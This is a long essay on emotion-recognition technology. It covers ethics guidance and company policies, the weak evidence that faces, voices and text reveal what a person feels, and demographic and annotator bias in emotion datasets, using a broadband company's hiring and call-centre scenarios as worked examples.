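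An appendix lists 57 recommendations drawn from the discussion, 20 of them about data. Mohammad says developers should not claim that a system determines a person's emotional state from speech, a face or a way of walking. They should not use it to make decisions automatically, and people who use it to help them decide should treat it as one source of information among many. He also asks developers to disclose automated decisions, obtain meaningful consent, and release annotators' original labels alongside any combined ones. Outsiders can easily check some of these recommendations, such as whether a team released its labels, but it is nearly impossible for them to check others, such as whether the team thought about how people might misuse the system. Mohammad adds that following all the recommendations does not guarantee that a system is ethical.

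### Scoring a job interview

Suppose the broadband company needs forty new phone agents, and a vendor offers software that scores recorded video interviews. The software analyses each candidate's face, voice and words, gives scores such as "enthusiasm 0.3" and "nervousness 0.7", and rejects everyone below a cut-off. Mohammad calls inferring job suitability from emotional patterns especially fraught, though he does not assess such a product in detail. His considerations can be grouped by how applying them would affect the product.

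Several of these considerations are enough to stop the tool in this form, because it claims to measure what candidates feel and rejects people without a human decision. The vendor could nominally fix both problems by renaming the score "sounds nervous to most listeners" and asking a recruiter to approve each rejection. However, a recruiter with 600 recordings and a ranked list will probably watch only the recordings at the top, and Mohammad warns that a system can bias the people it is supposed to assist.

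The vendor would also have to show that the scores help with hiring. Mohammad argues that there is little or no evidence for basing hiring decisions on personality tests, even when their results are accurate, and the same objection applies to these scores. Candidates who sound enthusiastic in a recorded interview may not become better phone agents, and a ten-minute practice call might predict performance more accurately. The vendor could test this, and good evidence that the scores help would answer the objection.

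Two other objections would be harder to resolve. Mohammad says that existing systems cannot handle how emotion varies between people, or within one person because of illness, and should therefore not be used where their decisions could harm people's lives. In his general template for ethics sheets, he also advises against uses that affect someone's livelihood unless there is a clear case for them. He also calls for meaningful consent, but a candidate who needs the job is in a poor position to refuse.

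If the vendor somehow overcame these objections, other considerations would still change the product:

- **Training data.** The vendor would need recordings of real interviews with people like the company's applicants, since a model trained on actors may fail on them.
- **Inputs.** It would probably drop the face. Mohammad sees little credible evidence that facial expressions reveal inner emotional states, though he thinks language can reveal something about them.
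- **Testing.** It would publish separate error rates for groups such as autistic candidates and people interviewing in a second language.
- **Candidates' rights.** The company would tell candidates about the software beforehand, show them their scores and let them challenge a result.

Some considerations would have little bearing on the tool. Social media platforms' terms of service are irrelevant if the vendor records its own interviews with permission. The right against self-incrimination matters little when nobody is accusing the candidate of a crime, and a small model's energy use is unlikely to be a deciding factor.

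Mohammad does not rank the considerations, so someone has to weigh them to make these judgements. A vendor that treated all fifty as equally important could address forty-five, explain why the other five were difficult, and launch the product. The format allows this, although it would be a poor reading of his work.

The considerations are more useful for choosing between designs. For example, the vendor could offer a practice tool that job seekers use at home, which tells them when listeners may find an answer flat and sends nothing to employers. The people being measured would get the benefit and could stop at any time, and a mistake would usually waste only some practice time. The tool might still teach everyone the same approved way of sounding keen.

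### Other frameworks and standards

Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, noted that only 11 of 84 general statements on AI ethics mentioned emotion recognition. He presented his framework at an affective computing conference whose theme that year was ethics. The framework divides responsibility between developers, who make the software, and operators, who use it on people, to stop each from blaming the other when something goes wrong.

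Developers are mainly responsible for what Ong calls provable beneficence, which requires evidence that the software's benefit to the person whose emotions it reads outweighs the harm to that person. The software also has to be scientifically valid, treat groups fairly and work on people outside its training data, and the developer has to be open about its limits. Operators are mainly responsible for stewardship, which includes protecting the data, checking how the software affects people and keeping to a purpose chosen in advance. In Ong's example, a bank departs from that purpose when it reads customers' emotions to improve its service and later uses the same data to judge their creditworthiness.

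Dividing responsibility between developer and user helps when a system is used on a new population. If an employer in Asia buys software trained mostly on white European faces, the employer is responsible for using it, but only the developer can retrain it. Ong wants the employer to demand evidence during contract negotiations that the software works on the employer's own applicants, and to supply data for the tests.

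Ong also notes that job candidates may feel an employer using hiring tools is turning their emotions against them. He asks how to weigh the risks to candidates against the benefit to the employer, and leaves the question open. His own definition seems to answer it, because it includes only benefits to the person whose emotions are read. The employer's savings would not count, and a rejected candidate gets no obvious benefit. A vendor could reply that candidates benefit if its software is fairer than human interviewers, but it would have to prove that the software is fairer.

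At the same conference, Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues presented a checklist of twelve guidelines in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*. Seven of the nine authors worked at Microsoft, and another was Rosalind Picard. They grouped the guidelines under communication with users, informed consent, calibration to the setting and plans for errors. For example, users should be able to describe in their own words what they have agreed to and delete measurements that identify them.

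The researchers also suggested designs that still depend on sensors but infer less about a person's inner state. A car can report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness". A stress app can tell its user that her heart rate has changed and let her decide what it means.

One of the twelve guidelines is that people must be able to refuse emotion recognition without losing important opportunities. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that hiring tools struggle to meet it, and suggest using emotion recognition to help interviewers conduct better interviews. This would keep a person in charge of the decision, but the candidate would still have little choice about being measured. A version that analysed only the interviewer, perhaps to point out a hostile tone, would avoid this problem for candidates, but the interviewer, as an employee, would then face it.

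In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published a formal standard, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014), five years after approving the project. It applies to systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states, and covers them from development to retirement. Its stated purpose is to help designers promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. The standard is free to read for personal use.

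In 2026 the association added IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy*, which covers general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or similar partner. Andrew McStay, the media scholar who studied companies' views on emotional privacy, chaired the working group.

| Guidance | Audience | Main demand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad | Mainly researchers, developers and teachers | Think through fifty considerations before building | Nobody, though others can publish rival sheets |
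| Ong | Developers and operators, with advice for regulators | Developers prove benefit; operators use data responsibly | Outside experts, internal critics and, he hopes, public auditors |
| Hernandez and colleagues | People designing applications | Meet twelve guidelines on communication, consent, calibration and errors | The designers, alongside ethics boards and existing law |
| IEEE | Organisations that design, make or use the technology | Follow guidance from development to retirement | Mainly the adopting organisation, since the standard is voluntary |

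Ong gives the most attention to how these systems and their use could be checked. He suggests that developers employ engineers to attack their own systems, and that operators appoint someone to argue for the people being measured. He also suggests that regulators could run accuracy tests like those a US standards agency conducts on face recognition software. Companies can still choose not to follow any of these proposals.

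### Whether the guidance changes anything

Mohammad calls his ethics sheet one perspective among many and says he does not speak for the field. He wrote it mainly about text, although many of the considerations also apply to faces and voices. He also warns developers about ethics washing, or paying superficial attention to ethics for appearances. A company could cite a list of fifty considerations in its marketing without changing a product, and customers would struggle to tell whether anything had changed.

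Guidance for developers is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. A developer following Mohammad's approach would consult the sheet before collecting data and training a model. A manager who asks a chatbot whether a candidate sounds enthusiastic collects no data and trains no model, and may not think of herself as a developer. The company that trained the chatbot may never have tested it on interviews, in which case it could not supply the evidence that Ong wants operators to demand. The newer IEEE document covers general-purpose systems, but only those marketed as partners or assistants.

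The best evidence that guidance works would be products that developers changed or dropped because of it. The surveys mostly measure what researchers write in their papers, which is easier. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* reviewed 154 papers on text from 2014 to 2022 and found that more than 50 had created a dataset, but only a few had collected information about who the annotators were, which Mohammad recommends. Nearly all of those papers were probably under way before his sheet appeared, so they show what researchers did before it. The reviewers praise the sheet, so it has at least reached people in the field.

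*Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a survey of research in the neighbouring field of emotionally responsive robots for well-being, found that fewer than half of the papers (41%) mentioned any ethical implications. Of those that did, 69 discussed several issues fairly thoroughly, so researchers who engage with ethics may do it properly.

Conferences have started to require authors to address ethics. The Chen Institute (2022), a sponsor of that year's main affective computing conference, reported that papers had to include a section on ethical impact. At the next conference, *Ethical Risks, Concerns, and Practices of Affective Computing* (2023) analysed the ethical impact statements in 70 accepted papers.

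The organisers of FG 2025, a conference on face and gesture recognition, told authors in their *Ethical Impact Statement Guidelines* (2025) to discuss possible harms, describe how they had reduced them, and explain why the benefits outweighed the remaining risks. Reviewers received the same checklist and could reject a paper with serious risks that its benefits did not justify. This gives researchers a reason to comply, since they need publications. The guidelines' reading list includes work by Ong and by Hernandez and colleagues but not Mohammad's sheet, so his ideas may have spread less than the number of considerations in the sheet would suggest.

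Requiring an ethics statement does not ensure that researchers consider the ethics of their work. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field often left such statements out, and that many who wrote them did not engage with the ethics of their work. It recommends publishing good examples and collecting the statements a week before the paper deadline, so that authors do not write them as an afterthought. Researchers have usually finished the system by then, however, and Mohammad wanted them to consider the ethics before they started.

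### Limits that companies set for themselves

Some companies have withdrawn products or placed restrictions on their customers. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. It said its analysis of language had improved so much that the visual part no longer added significant value. The company removed the most criticised input but continued to assess candidates' answers with software.

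Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop offering emotion inference through its Azure face analysis service. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across people and settings, and privacy. Existing customers had a year to stop using the feature, and Microsoft kept the option of using such technology in tools for disabled people. The withdrawal was substantial, since Ong had named the service a year earlier as one of the most mature commercial products for reading facial expressions. Guidelines by Hernandez and colleagues, which came from Microsoft eight months before the announcement, had raised similar concerns, but this does not show that they caused the decision.

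AI laboratories can also restrict emotion recognition through their usage policies. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European ban covers the same settings and has the same exceptions, so the law may have shaped the rule as much as the company's own judgement did. The rule would not obviously stop the broadband company from scoring its own customers, because they are not its workers.

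Hume AI sells software that analyses emotional expression. Its *Use case guidelines* require commercial customers to follow ethical guidelines from The Hume Initiative. They also tell customers to work out which signals matter in their own setting, because anger on a football field sounds different from anger on a customer service call. These conditions have more force than an ethics sheet, since Hume can presumably cut off a customer who breaks them. But Hume would first have to find out about the breach, and it would lose business by cutting the customer off.

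## Whether outward signs show what a person feels

Microsoft gave scientific disagreement as one reason for withdrawing emotion inference from its face analysis service. Much of that disagreement is about how well expressions indicate emotions, for example how likely it is that a person is angry if a camera detects a scowl.

### Reliability and specificity

An outward sign is good evidence of an emotion only if it is both reliable and specific. A sign is reliable if the emotion often produces it. If people scowled in 80 of every 100 angry moments, scowling would be a reliable sign of anger. A sign is specific if it seldom appears without the emotion. People also scowl when they concentrate or when the sun is in their eyes, and the more often they do, the weaker a scowl is as evidence of anger.

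An outward sign must be both reliable and specific to show what a person feels. Blinking is a very reliable sign of anger because angry people blink, but everyone else blinks too, so it doesn't help identify who is angry. Throwing a plate at the wall may be quite specific to anger, but most angry people don't do it, so an observer who relied on this sign would miss nearly all cases of anger.

Researchers usually provoke an emotion and then observe the person's face. Software has to infer the emotion from the face, which Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call reverse inference in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They argue that a sign justifies this inference only if it is reliable and specific, the result holds in other settings and populations, and there is independent evidence that people felt the emotion. Following earlier researchers, they count a rate of 70% to 90% as strong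 evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

### What faces do

Crawford cited this review in her criticism of the industry. Its five authors, who work in psychology, neuroscience and computing, examined research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The research covered adults in industrialised and remote societies, young children, and people born blind.

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip meant to provoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and code their facial movements from video. The largest summary available to Barrett and colleagues covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%.

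Press accounts differ on how often people scowl when angry. Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that they do so about 25% of the time, while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%. Both figures fall within the review's range and count as weak evidence. Neither should be treated as precise, because each bar in the review's charts of separate emotions is based on between one and sixteen studies.

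The evidence on specificity is even weaker, because most studies never reported how often people made the "angry" face when they were not angry. Barrett and colleagues therefore list it as unknown for adults. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, though, describes an experiment in which people smiled at both a delightful task and a frustrating one. Even the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is often considered sincere, is a poor guide to joy. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with other people, which suggests that the smile had at least as much to do with company as with joy.

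Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a fuller version of their summary. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021) reported an average co-occurrence of .13 for complete expressions alone and .23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was .30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

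A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is about one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that the association would have been larger if the meta-analysis had included studies that followed the same person through several emotions.

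Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected, which matters to a psychologist testing a theory. But differences in feeling then account for only about 9% of the differences in expression, so an employer who judges a worker's feelings from one expression has little evidence to go on.

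*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) addresses the possible objection that ordinary people in laboratories are not very expressive. The study used 604 photographs of well-known actors performing detailed scenarios that contained no emotion words. In one scenario, recounted in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, a biker walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle.

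In one study, actors were photographed acting out written scenarios. About 840 volunteers rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, and three experts coded the actors' facial movements. The actors used many different faces for the same emotion and similar faces for different ones. Two more groups of volunteers then rated the faces, one seeing them alone and the other seeing them with the scenarios. The two sets of ratings did not reliably match, and the emotional meaning came mainly from the scenario. The study is strong evidence against the idea that each emotion has a fixed facial expression. However, still photographs leave out movement, and actors show the emotion they mean to convey, so the study cannot show what anyone felt.

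Annotators agree about faces more often than the variability of faces might suggest, probably partly because they choose from a short list of labels. In one study, people from several countries described faces in their own words, and they used words for anger only about 40% of the time for the face closest to the standard scowl. In other experiments, people readily called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" when given that option. A dataset that permits only six labels can therefore make faces seem less ambiguous than they are.

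Many experts still see some merit in the older view. Barrett and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 survey in which 119 of 149 emotion researchers said there was compelling evidence for universal signals of some emotions in the face or voice. The survey did not cover how much those signals vary, which a buyer of the software would need to know.

### How often a scowl means anger

Suppose the broadband company puts a camera on the service desk in one of its shops, and customers are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments at the desk, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that customers scowl in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. The 25% is close to the published estimates, but the 5% is a guess because researchers have rarely measured it.

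Angry customers then scowl in 25 moments, and customers who are not angry scowl in 45 of the remaining 900. Only 25 of the 70 scowls, or 36%, mean anger. The general formula is:

p(anger, given a scowl) = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the share of angry moments with a scowl, f is the share of other moments with a scowl, and b is the base rate of anger.

Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 observed moments, and scowl in 25 of those and in 45 of the other 900. A supervisor who treated every scowl as anger would be wrong nearly two times in three and would miss 75 of the angry moments. The vendor of a system that did the same could still advertise 88% accuracy, because the system would be right about 25 angry moments and 855 others, although a system that never reported anger would be 90% accurate.

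The answer changes a great deal with the setting:

| Setting | Angry moments in 1,000 | Scowls with anger | Scowls without anger | Share of scowls that mean anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 20 | 5 | 49 | 9% |
| Ordinary day | 100 | 25 | 45 | 36% |
| Queue of customers who were charged twice | 400 | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Ordinary day, but customers are reading small print | 100 | 25 | 270 | 8% |

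A scowl is equally good evidence of anger in the first three settings, since it is five times as common in anger as otherwise. Only the base rate of anger differs. In the queue, the company already knew from its billing records that people were angry in 40% of moments before it switched on the camera, so much of the 77% comes from that base rate.

In the last setting, I assume people scowl in 30% of the moments when they are not angry, because they are squinting to read. Seeing a scowl then makes anger slightly less likely. A system that analyzes only the face cannot distinguish this setting from an ordinary day.

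Extra signals can make the system's detection of anger more reliable. Suppose that customers shout in half of all angry moments and in 5% of other moments, and that scowling and shouting occur independently within each group. When the system detects both signs, the chance of anger on an ordinary day rises from 36% to about 85%. But both signs appear together in only about an eighth of angry moments, so requiring both makes the system miss more anger. The gain in reliability also shrinks if the two signs share a cause, such as a noisy shop where everyone shouts and squints.

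The assumption that people scowl in 5% of moments when they are not angry has not been measured, yet it affects the result as much as any other number in the calculation. If the rate is only 1%, people are angry during 74% of their scowls on an ordinary day. If it is 10%, that share falls to 22%. Better cameras would not settle which rate is right, because the calculation already assumes that the software detects scowls perfectly.

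### The case for richer signals

Some researchers think critics have tested too simple a theory. The psychologists Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues wrote a commentary published with the 2019 review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they argued that most scientists find facial expressions meaningful without expecting them to match six emotions one-to-one. They wanted researchers to measure the voice, head and body as well as the face, to capture responses such as an embarrassed smile or a sympathetic murmur. Cowen later founded Hume AI.

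Keltner had already moved away from the strictest form of basic emotion theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, he and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and look for signals of those emotions in gaze, touch, voice, posture and how an expression changes over time. On this view, a still image of a scowl is a poor test because it leaves out most of the signal.

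Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used machine learning to test whether particular facial expressions go with particular social settings, such as weddings and sporting competitions (abstract posted on Bownds's blog, 2020). In 6 million videos from 144 countries, they found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar settings around the world. That is hard to explain if facial movements vary without any pattern.

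The finding supports a link between faces and situations, but it does not show what the people in the videos felt, since nobody asked them. A guest may smile at a wedding because she is happy, because a photographer is pointing a camera at her, or because guests are supposed to smile. A company would still need evidence linking situations to feelings.

In their review, Barrett and colleagues had answered the argument from richer categories by writing that claims about 20 or more emotions use the same methods as claims about six and are supported by far fewer studies. One search of the psychology literature found over 700 entries on facial expression and the usual six emotions, but fewer than 70 for a list that included love, shame and guilt. Very few of the studies on additional emotions measured people's spontaneous facial movements.

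The two camps are closer on context than their exchanges suggest. Barrett thinks the situation supplies most of a face's meaning, but she allows in her review that many weak signals together might identify an emotion, especially if researchers study each person separately. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* gives this some support. It followed tennis players through matches and compared what they felt after each point with what they showed. Within players, the correlation was .58 after points won and .64 after points lost, about twice the .30 in the meta-analysis.

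A tennis match is close to an ideal case for reading feelings from outward signs, because everyone knows who won the point, the feelings are strong, and players have little reason to hide them. A job interview has none of these advantages. Neither side's evidence supports a product that names a stranger's feeling from the face alone.

### Voice

Most speech datasets have no labels for what the speaker felt. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used two that do. As far as they know, these are the only speech datasets in which speakers rated their own valence and arousal on scales.

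The more natural collection, MuSE, contains 273 monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated themselves immediately after talking. The researchers took a voice model trained on listeners' ratings of podcasts and compared its predictions with listeners' ratings and with the speakers' own. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

For arousal, the model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings and 0.03 against speakers' own ratings. It had learned to predict who sounded excited, which was almost unrelated to who felt excited. The gap was smaller for valence, with scores of 0.42 against listeners' ratings and 0.26 against speakers' own.

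A larger model may not solve the arousal problem, because human listeners did no better; their arousal ratings showed no agreement with the speakers' own. Software could still find a cue that people miss, but it would have to learn that cue from speakers' self-reports, which are scarce. When the researchers trained the voice model further on self-reports from the other collection, its valence score on MuSE fell to 0.04.

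The other collection, IEMOCAP, is a popular dataset of acted dialogues. The voice model's predictions agreed much better with the speakers' own ratings there, at 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. But the speakers had rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they were partly observers of their own performances. The researchers think this is probably why the scores were higher.

MuSE is one small collection, and a single rating for two minutes of speech may miss changes in how the speaker felt. Still, the result is a problem for call-centre software. Voice models usually predict arousal best when researchers check them against listeners' ratings, but here they failed to predict speakers' own ratings of arousal. Even accurate predictions of both pleasantness and arousal would not identify anger, since a frightened caller may also feel unpleasant and highly aroused.

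### Text

A customer who types "I'm furious" states the feeling directly, though the statement may be false or exaggerated. Most messages contain no such statement, so readers have to infer the feeling from other signs. In the role-played customer service chats that Labat and colleagues studied, outside annotators agreed with one another far more than with the customers who had written the messages.

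El-Tawil and colleagues found a similar gap in transcripts of the MuSE monologues. Two text models scored 0.62 and 0.64 for valence against outside raters' ratings, but only about 0.31 against the speakers' own. OpenAI's open general-purpose language model, gpt-oss-20B, reached 0.34 against the speakers' ratings without special training. Human ratings, averaged over each monologue, reached 0.35. The language model was therefore about as good as people at predicting how speakers rated themselves, and neither was very good at it. None of the text models predicted arousal well.

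The researchers found that text worked much better on passages that were more personally significant to the speaker, as rated from 1 to 5 by gpt-oss-20B. Its valence predictions reached 0.8 on the most significant monologues, but the models' scores fell to about zero on the least significant. This is plausible, since someone describing a parent's illness probably reveals more than someone describing a bus route.

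The 0.8 should be treated with some caution because the same model chose which monologues were significant and predicted how the speakers felt, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings by hand. Significant passages may also contain more extreme feelings, both good and bad, and a wider spread of feelings makes a high agreement score easier to get. The researchers found that significance was nearly unrelated to valence, but this would also be true if significant passages were more extreme in both directions.

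The pattern is also inconvenient for employers and call centres, because the software seems to work best on the disclosures people are most likely to regard as private and worst on routine talk, which makes up most of what they record.

### General-purpose models and self-reports

The models in that study received either sound or words, not both, and none received images of faces. A model that combines all three might do better, but many tests of multimodal models do not measure whether it can identify what a person feels. *EmotionHallucer* (2025), for example, found that models did best on written questions about emotion and progressively worse on images, sound and video. Its questions have answers fixed in advance, so a high score would show knowledge of emotion and skill at describing it, but not the ability to identify what a particular person felt.

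*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compares multimodal models with people on the emotions that video clips evoke. A model can do well at this by predicting that most people find a spider frightening, without detecting fear in anyone watching.

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) questions whether self-report is the right standard. It reports that a multimodal model captured how the brain's responses to different emotions relate to one another, or its "geometry of emotion", more accurately than people's own reports did. If so, self-reports leave out something that the brain registers. But knowing how emotions relate in general does not show what one person feels at a given moment, which is what a supervisor's screen is supposed to display.

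Researchers also can't determine what a person feels from bodily measurements alone. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure that consistently identifies one emotion and distinguishes it from the others. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. To look for a bodily sign of anger, researchers first need to know who is angry, and they usually find out by asking.

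### What would settle it

A convincing study would follow many people through ordinary life, at work and at home, and ask them at unpredictable moments what they were feeling. It would record their faces, voices and words just before each question. Developers would finalize their system before testing it on new people in new places. The researchers would report how often each sign occurred with and without the emotion, and how common the emotion was. Barrett and colleagues recommend much of this, including measuring the same person repeatedly in different situations.

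The most informative test would compare predictions of what people report feeling based on the situation alone, such as a customer having been charged twice, with predictions that also use the person's face and voice. If adding face and voice greatly improved the predictions across many settings, the critics' scientific objection would be much weaker for those emotions and settings. If it improved them very little, even with good recordings and a capable model, vendors would have little basis for claiming that these signals show what a person feels.

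Self-reports would limit what even this study could prove. Some people have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions, and others will not admit to anger if they think their employer might see the answer. Researchers could reduce the second problem by keeping answers confidential, and check whether the results held among people who describe their feelings consistently.

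Many buyers do not need to wait for such a study, because they mainly want to predict what people will do. If the broadband company wants to predict which callers will cancel their contracts, it can cheaply check its predictions against its own cancellation records. But accurate predictions of cancellations would not justify labelling any caller "anger 0.8".

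## Whether bias in emotion datasets can be removed

Even if the broadband company accepts that its software can only predict what listeners would hear in a caller's voice, it still has to decide which listeners it means and whether the predictions are as good for one caller as for another. Both depend heavily on the dataset behind the software. Bias here means error that affects some groups of people more than others. Developers can reduce some of it with more data or better training, but some comes from disputes over whose reading of a voice is right, which more data will not settle.

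### Whose faces and voices

The organisers of a 2013 machine learning contest built FER2013, a set of about 36,000 small greyscale photographs, by using emotion-related keywords to search the web for faces. AffectNet's creators did the same on a larger scale. According to *Facial Expression Editing with Continuous Emotion Labels* (2020), they searched in several languages on three search engines, and annotators labelled about 450,000 of the images by hand. A search for "angry man" finds pictures that someone has already described that way, so these datasets start out with other people's ideas of what anger looks like and who gets angry.

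In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) used software to guess the age, gender and race of the people in FER2013, AffectNet and two similar datasets. In each dataset, the software classified more than half of the faces as White and less than 5% as under 16 or over 54. A care home that bought a system trained on these images would be using it on an age group that the training data hardly covered.

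A dataset can also be biased when its groups are equally represented overall. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, separate representational bias, where a group is scarce overall, from stereotypical bias, where a group appears more often under some emotions than others. AffectNet has both. They estimate that White people make up 68% of its training images. Men and women are almost equal in number, but the angry faces include 17,803 men and 6,962 women, while the happy faces include 54,241 men and 79,797 women. A model can improve its score on such data by treating a woman's face as slight evidence against anger.

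Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested which kind of skew does more harm by making 66 smaller versions of AffectNet with different skews and training a model on each, repeating the process three times. The more a group's share varied from one emotion to another, the less fair the model tended to be, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. A group's overall share had almost no relationship with fairness across all the experiments, though some measures showed one in the experiments that varied only that share. The researchers warn that existing measures may miss some of the harm from under-representation.

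### Actors and posed smiles

Speech researchers can avoid stereotypical skew by hiring actors. CREMA-D, a widely used acted dataset, contains 7,442 clips of 91 actors speaking 12 sentences in six emotions. When every actor performs the same set of sentences and emotions, anger makes up the same share of each group's clips.

However, the actors bring their own ideas of how angry people sound, and these can include stereotypes about men, women and ethnic groups. Performances can also be unclear. CREMA-D reports that people who heard only the audio picked the intended emotion about 41% of the time.

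Many web photographs seem to be posed, although they are supposed to be more natural. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) checked 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, both collected from the web, and judged 46.5% and 35.3% of them, respectively, to be posed. They looked for signs such as a recognisable film actor, a plain studio background, or a smile without raised cheeks. The percentages are rough because the last sign is weak, as the Duchenne smile is a poor indicator of joy. Even so, developers who treat AffectNet's expressions as spontaneous are probably wrong about a large part of the dataset.

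### Labels and annotators

Someone who hears excitement in a CREMA-D clip has to label it happy, or perhaps angry, because "excited" is not an option. GoEmotions, which Google researchers released in 2020, offers 27 emotions and a neutral option for labeling Reddit comments. A longer list helps, but the labels still depend on who chooses them. Google's annotators were English speakers in India, and they may have missed some of the slang and sarcasm of Reddit's largely American users.

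| Dataset | Source | Labels | Who labelled it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | Web image searches | Six emotions and neutral | Search terms supplied the labels, and people removed mistakes | People matched the labels about 65% of the time |
| AffectNet | Web image searches | Seven emotions and neutral, plus valence and arousal | Usually one annotator per image | Two annotators agreed on 60.7% of 36,000 images |
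| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 27 emotions and neutral | Three to five annotators per comment | At least three annotators shared a label on 31% of comments |
| CREMA-D | 91 actors | Five emotions and neutral | At least seven listeners per clip | Listeners chose the intended emotion about 41% of the time from sound alone |

The AffectNet figure, from the dataset's original paper, *AffectNet* (2017), means that a second annotator would have changed about four labels in ten. *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021) found that people who relabelled a sample agreed well on valence but only moderately on arousal, partly because some used the scale differently from the rest. A model trained on the hand-labelled images also labelled another 550,000 images for AffectNet, so any bias in the human labels could spread to images that no annotator had looked at.

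Annotators often differ by community, which makes low agreement more harmful than if they differed at random. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which is often banter among African Americans but which White readers may take as an insult. The paper studies tweets in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In this dialect, "his ass" can simply mean "him", as in "I divorced his ass".

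Three African American annotators who spoke African American English and nine annotators who did not labelled 875 tweets from Los Angeles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on anger averaged 0.71 among the speakers and 0.50 among the non-speakers. In tweets with many features of the dialect, the non-speakers saw more disgust than the speakers did. The non-speakers' labels also depended more on profanity. The researchers acknowledge that three people cannot represent a whole community, but the speakers' agreement on anger suggests that they were responding to something the non-speakers often missed.

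### What a majority vote does

Suppose ten annotators label a clip of a loud, fast voice. Seven from one group hear "angry", and three from another hear "excited", so the majority label is "angry". On a test set of a hundred clips like this, a model that always outputs "angry" scores 100% but never agrees with the second group.

The problem is harder to spot in a mixed test set. If the groups agree on 800 of 1,000 clips and disagree on the other 200, the model can still have a published accuracy of 100% while agreeing with the second group only 80% of the time.

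Hiring more annotators can make the bias worse. Suppose the builders choose annotators at random from a large pool in which 70% would label a clip "angry" and 30% would label it "excited". The majority label is "angry" about 78% of the time with three annotators per clip, and about 92% of the time with eleven. Builders usually take consistent labels as a sign of quality, but these labels look more consistent only because the annotators who would choose "excited" are outvoted more often.

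Builders can handle the same seven-to-three split in other ways:

| Rule | Training label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Angry |
| Keep the proportions | Angry 0.7, excited 0.3 |
| Give each group equal weight | Angry 0.5, excited 0.5 |
| Keep a label for each group | Angry for the first group, excited for the second |
| Use only the speaker's own community | Angry or excited, depending on who is speaking |

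Keeping the proportions preserves the disagreement, but the supervisor won't see it if the screen shows only the top label. Giving the groups equal weight makes each of the three annotators count for more than twice as much as each of the seven. Dorn and colleagues used the last rule for tweets in the dialect. It makes the most sense if the aim is to recover what speakers meant to convey, but the builders must then know each speaker's community.

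Mohammad suggests publishing separate labels for each important group, but he also warns that keeping everyone's judgements means keeping those of annotators who are careless, racist or sexist. A rare label might be a valid reading that most people missed, a mistake, or a prejudice. Builders cannot tell which from the vote count, so they have to judge the annotators as well as the clips.

### From the dataset to the call centre

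A model usually does worse on data that differs from its training data. Hosseini and colleagues trained a model on three of four face datasets at a time and tested it on the fourth. When they tested it on AffectNet, accuracy fell to 45.9%, from 57.0% on new images from the training datasets. When they tested it on FER2013, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.2%. Some datasets are easier than others, so a drop like the one on AffectNet is not all due to bias.

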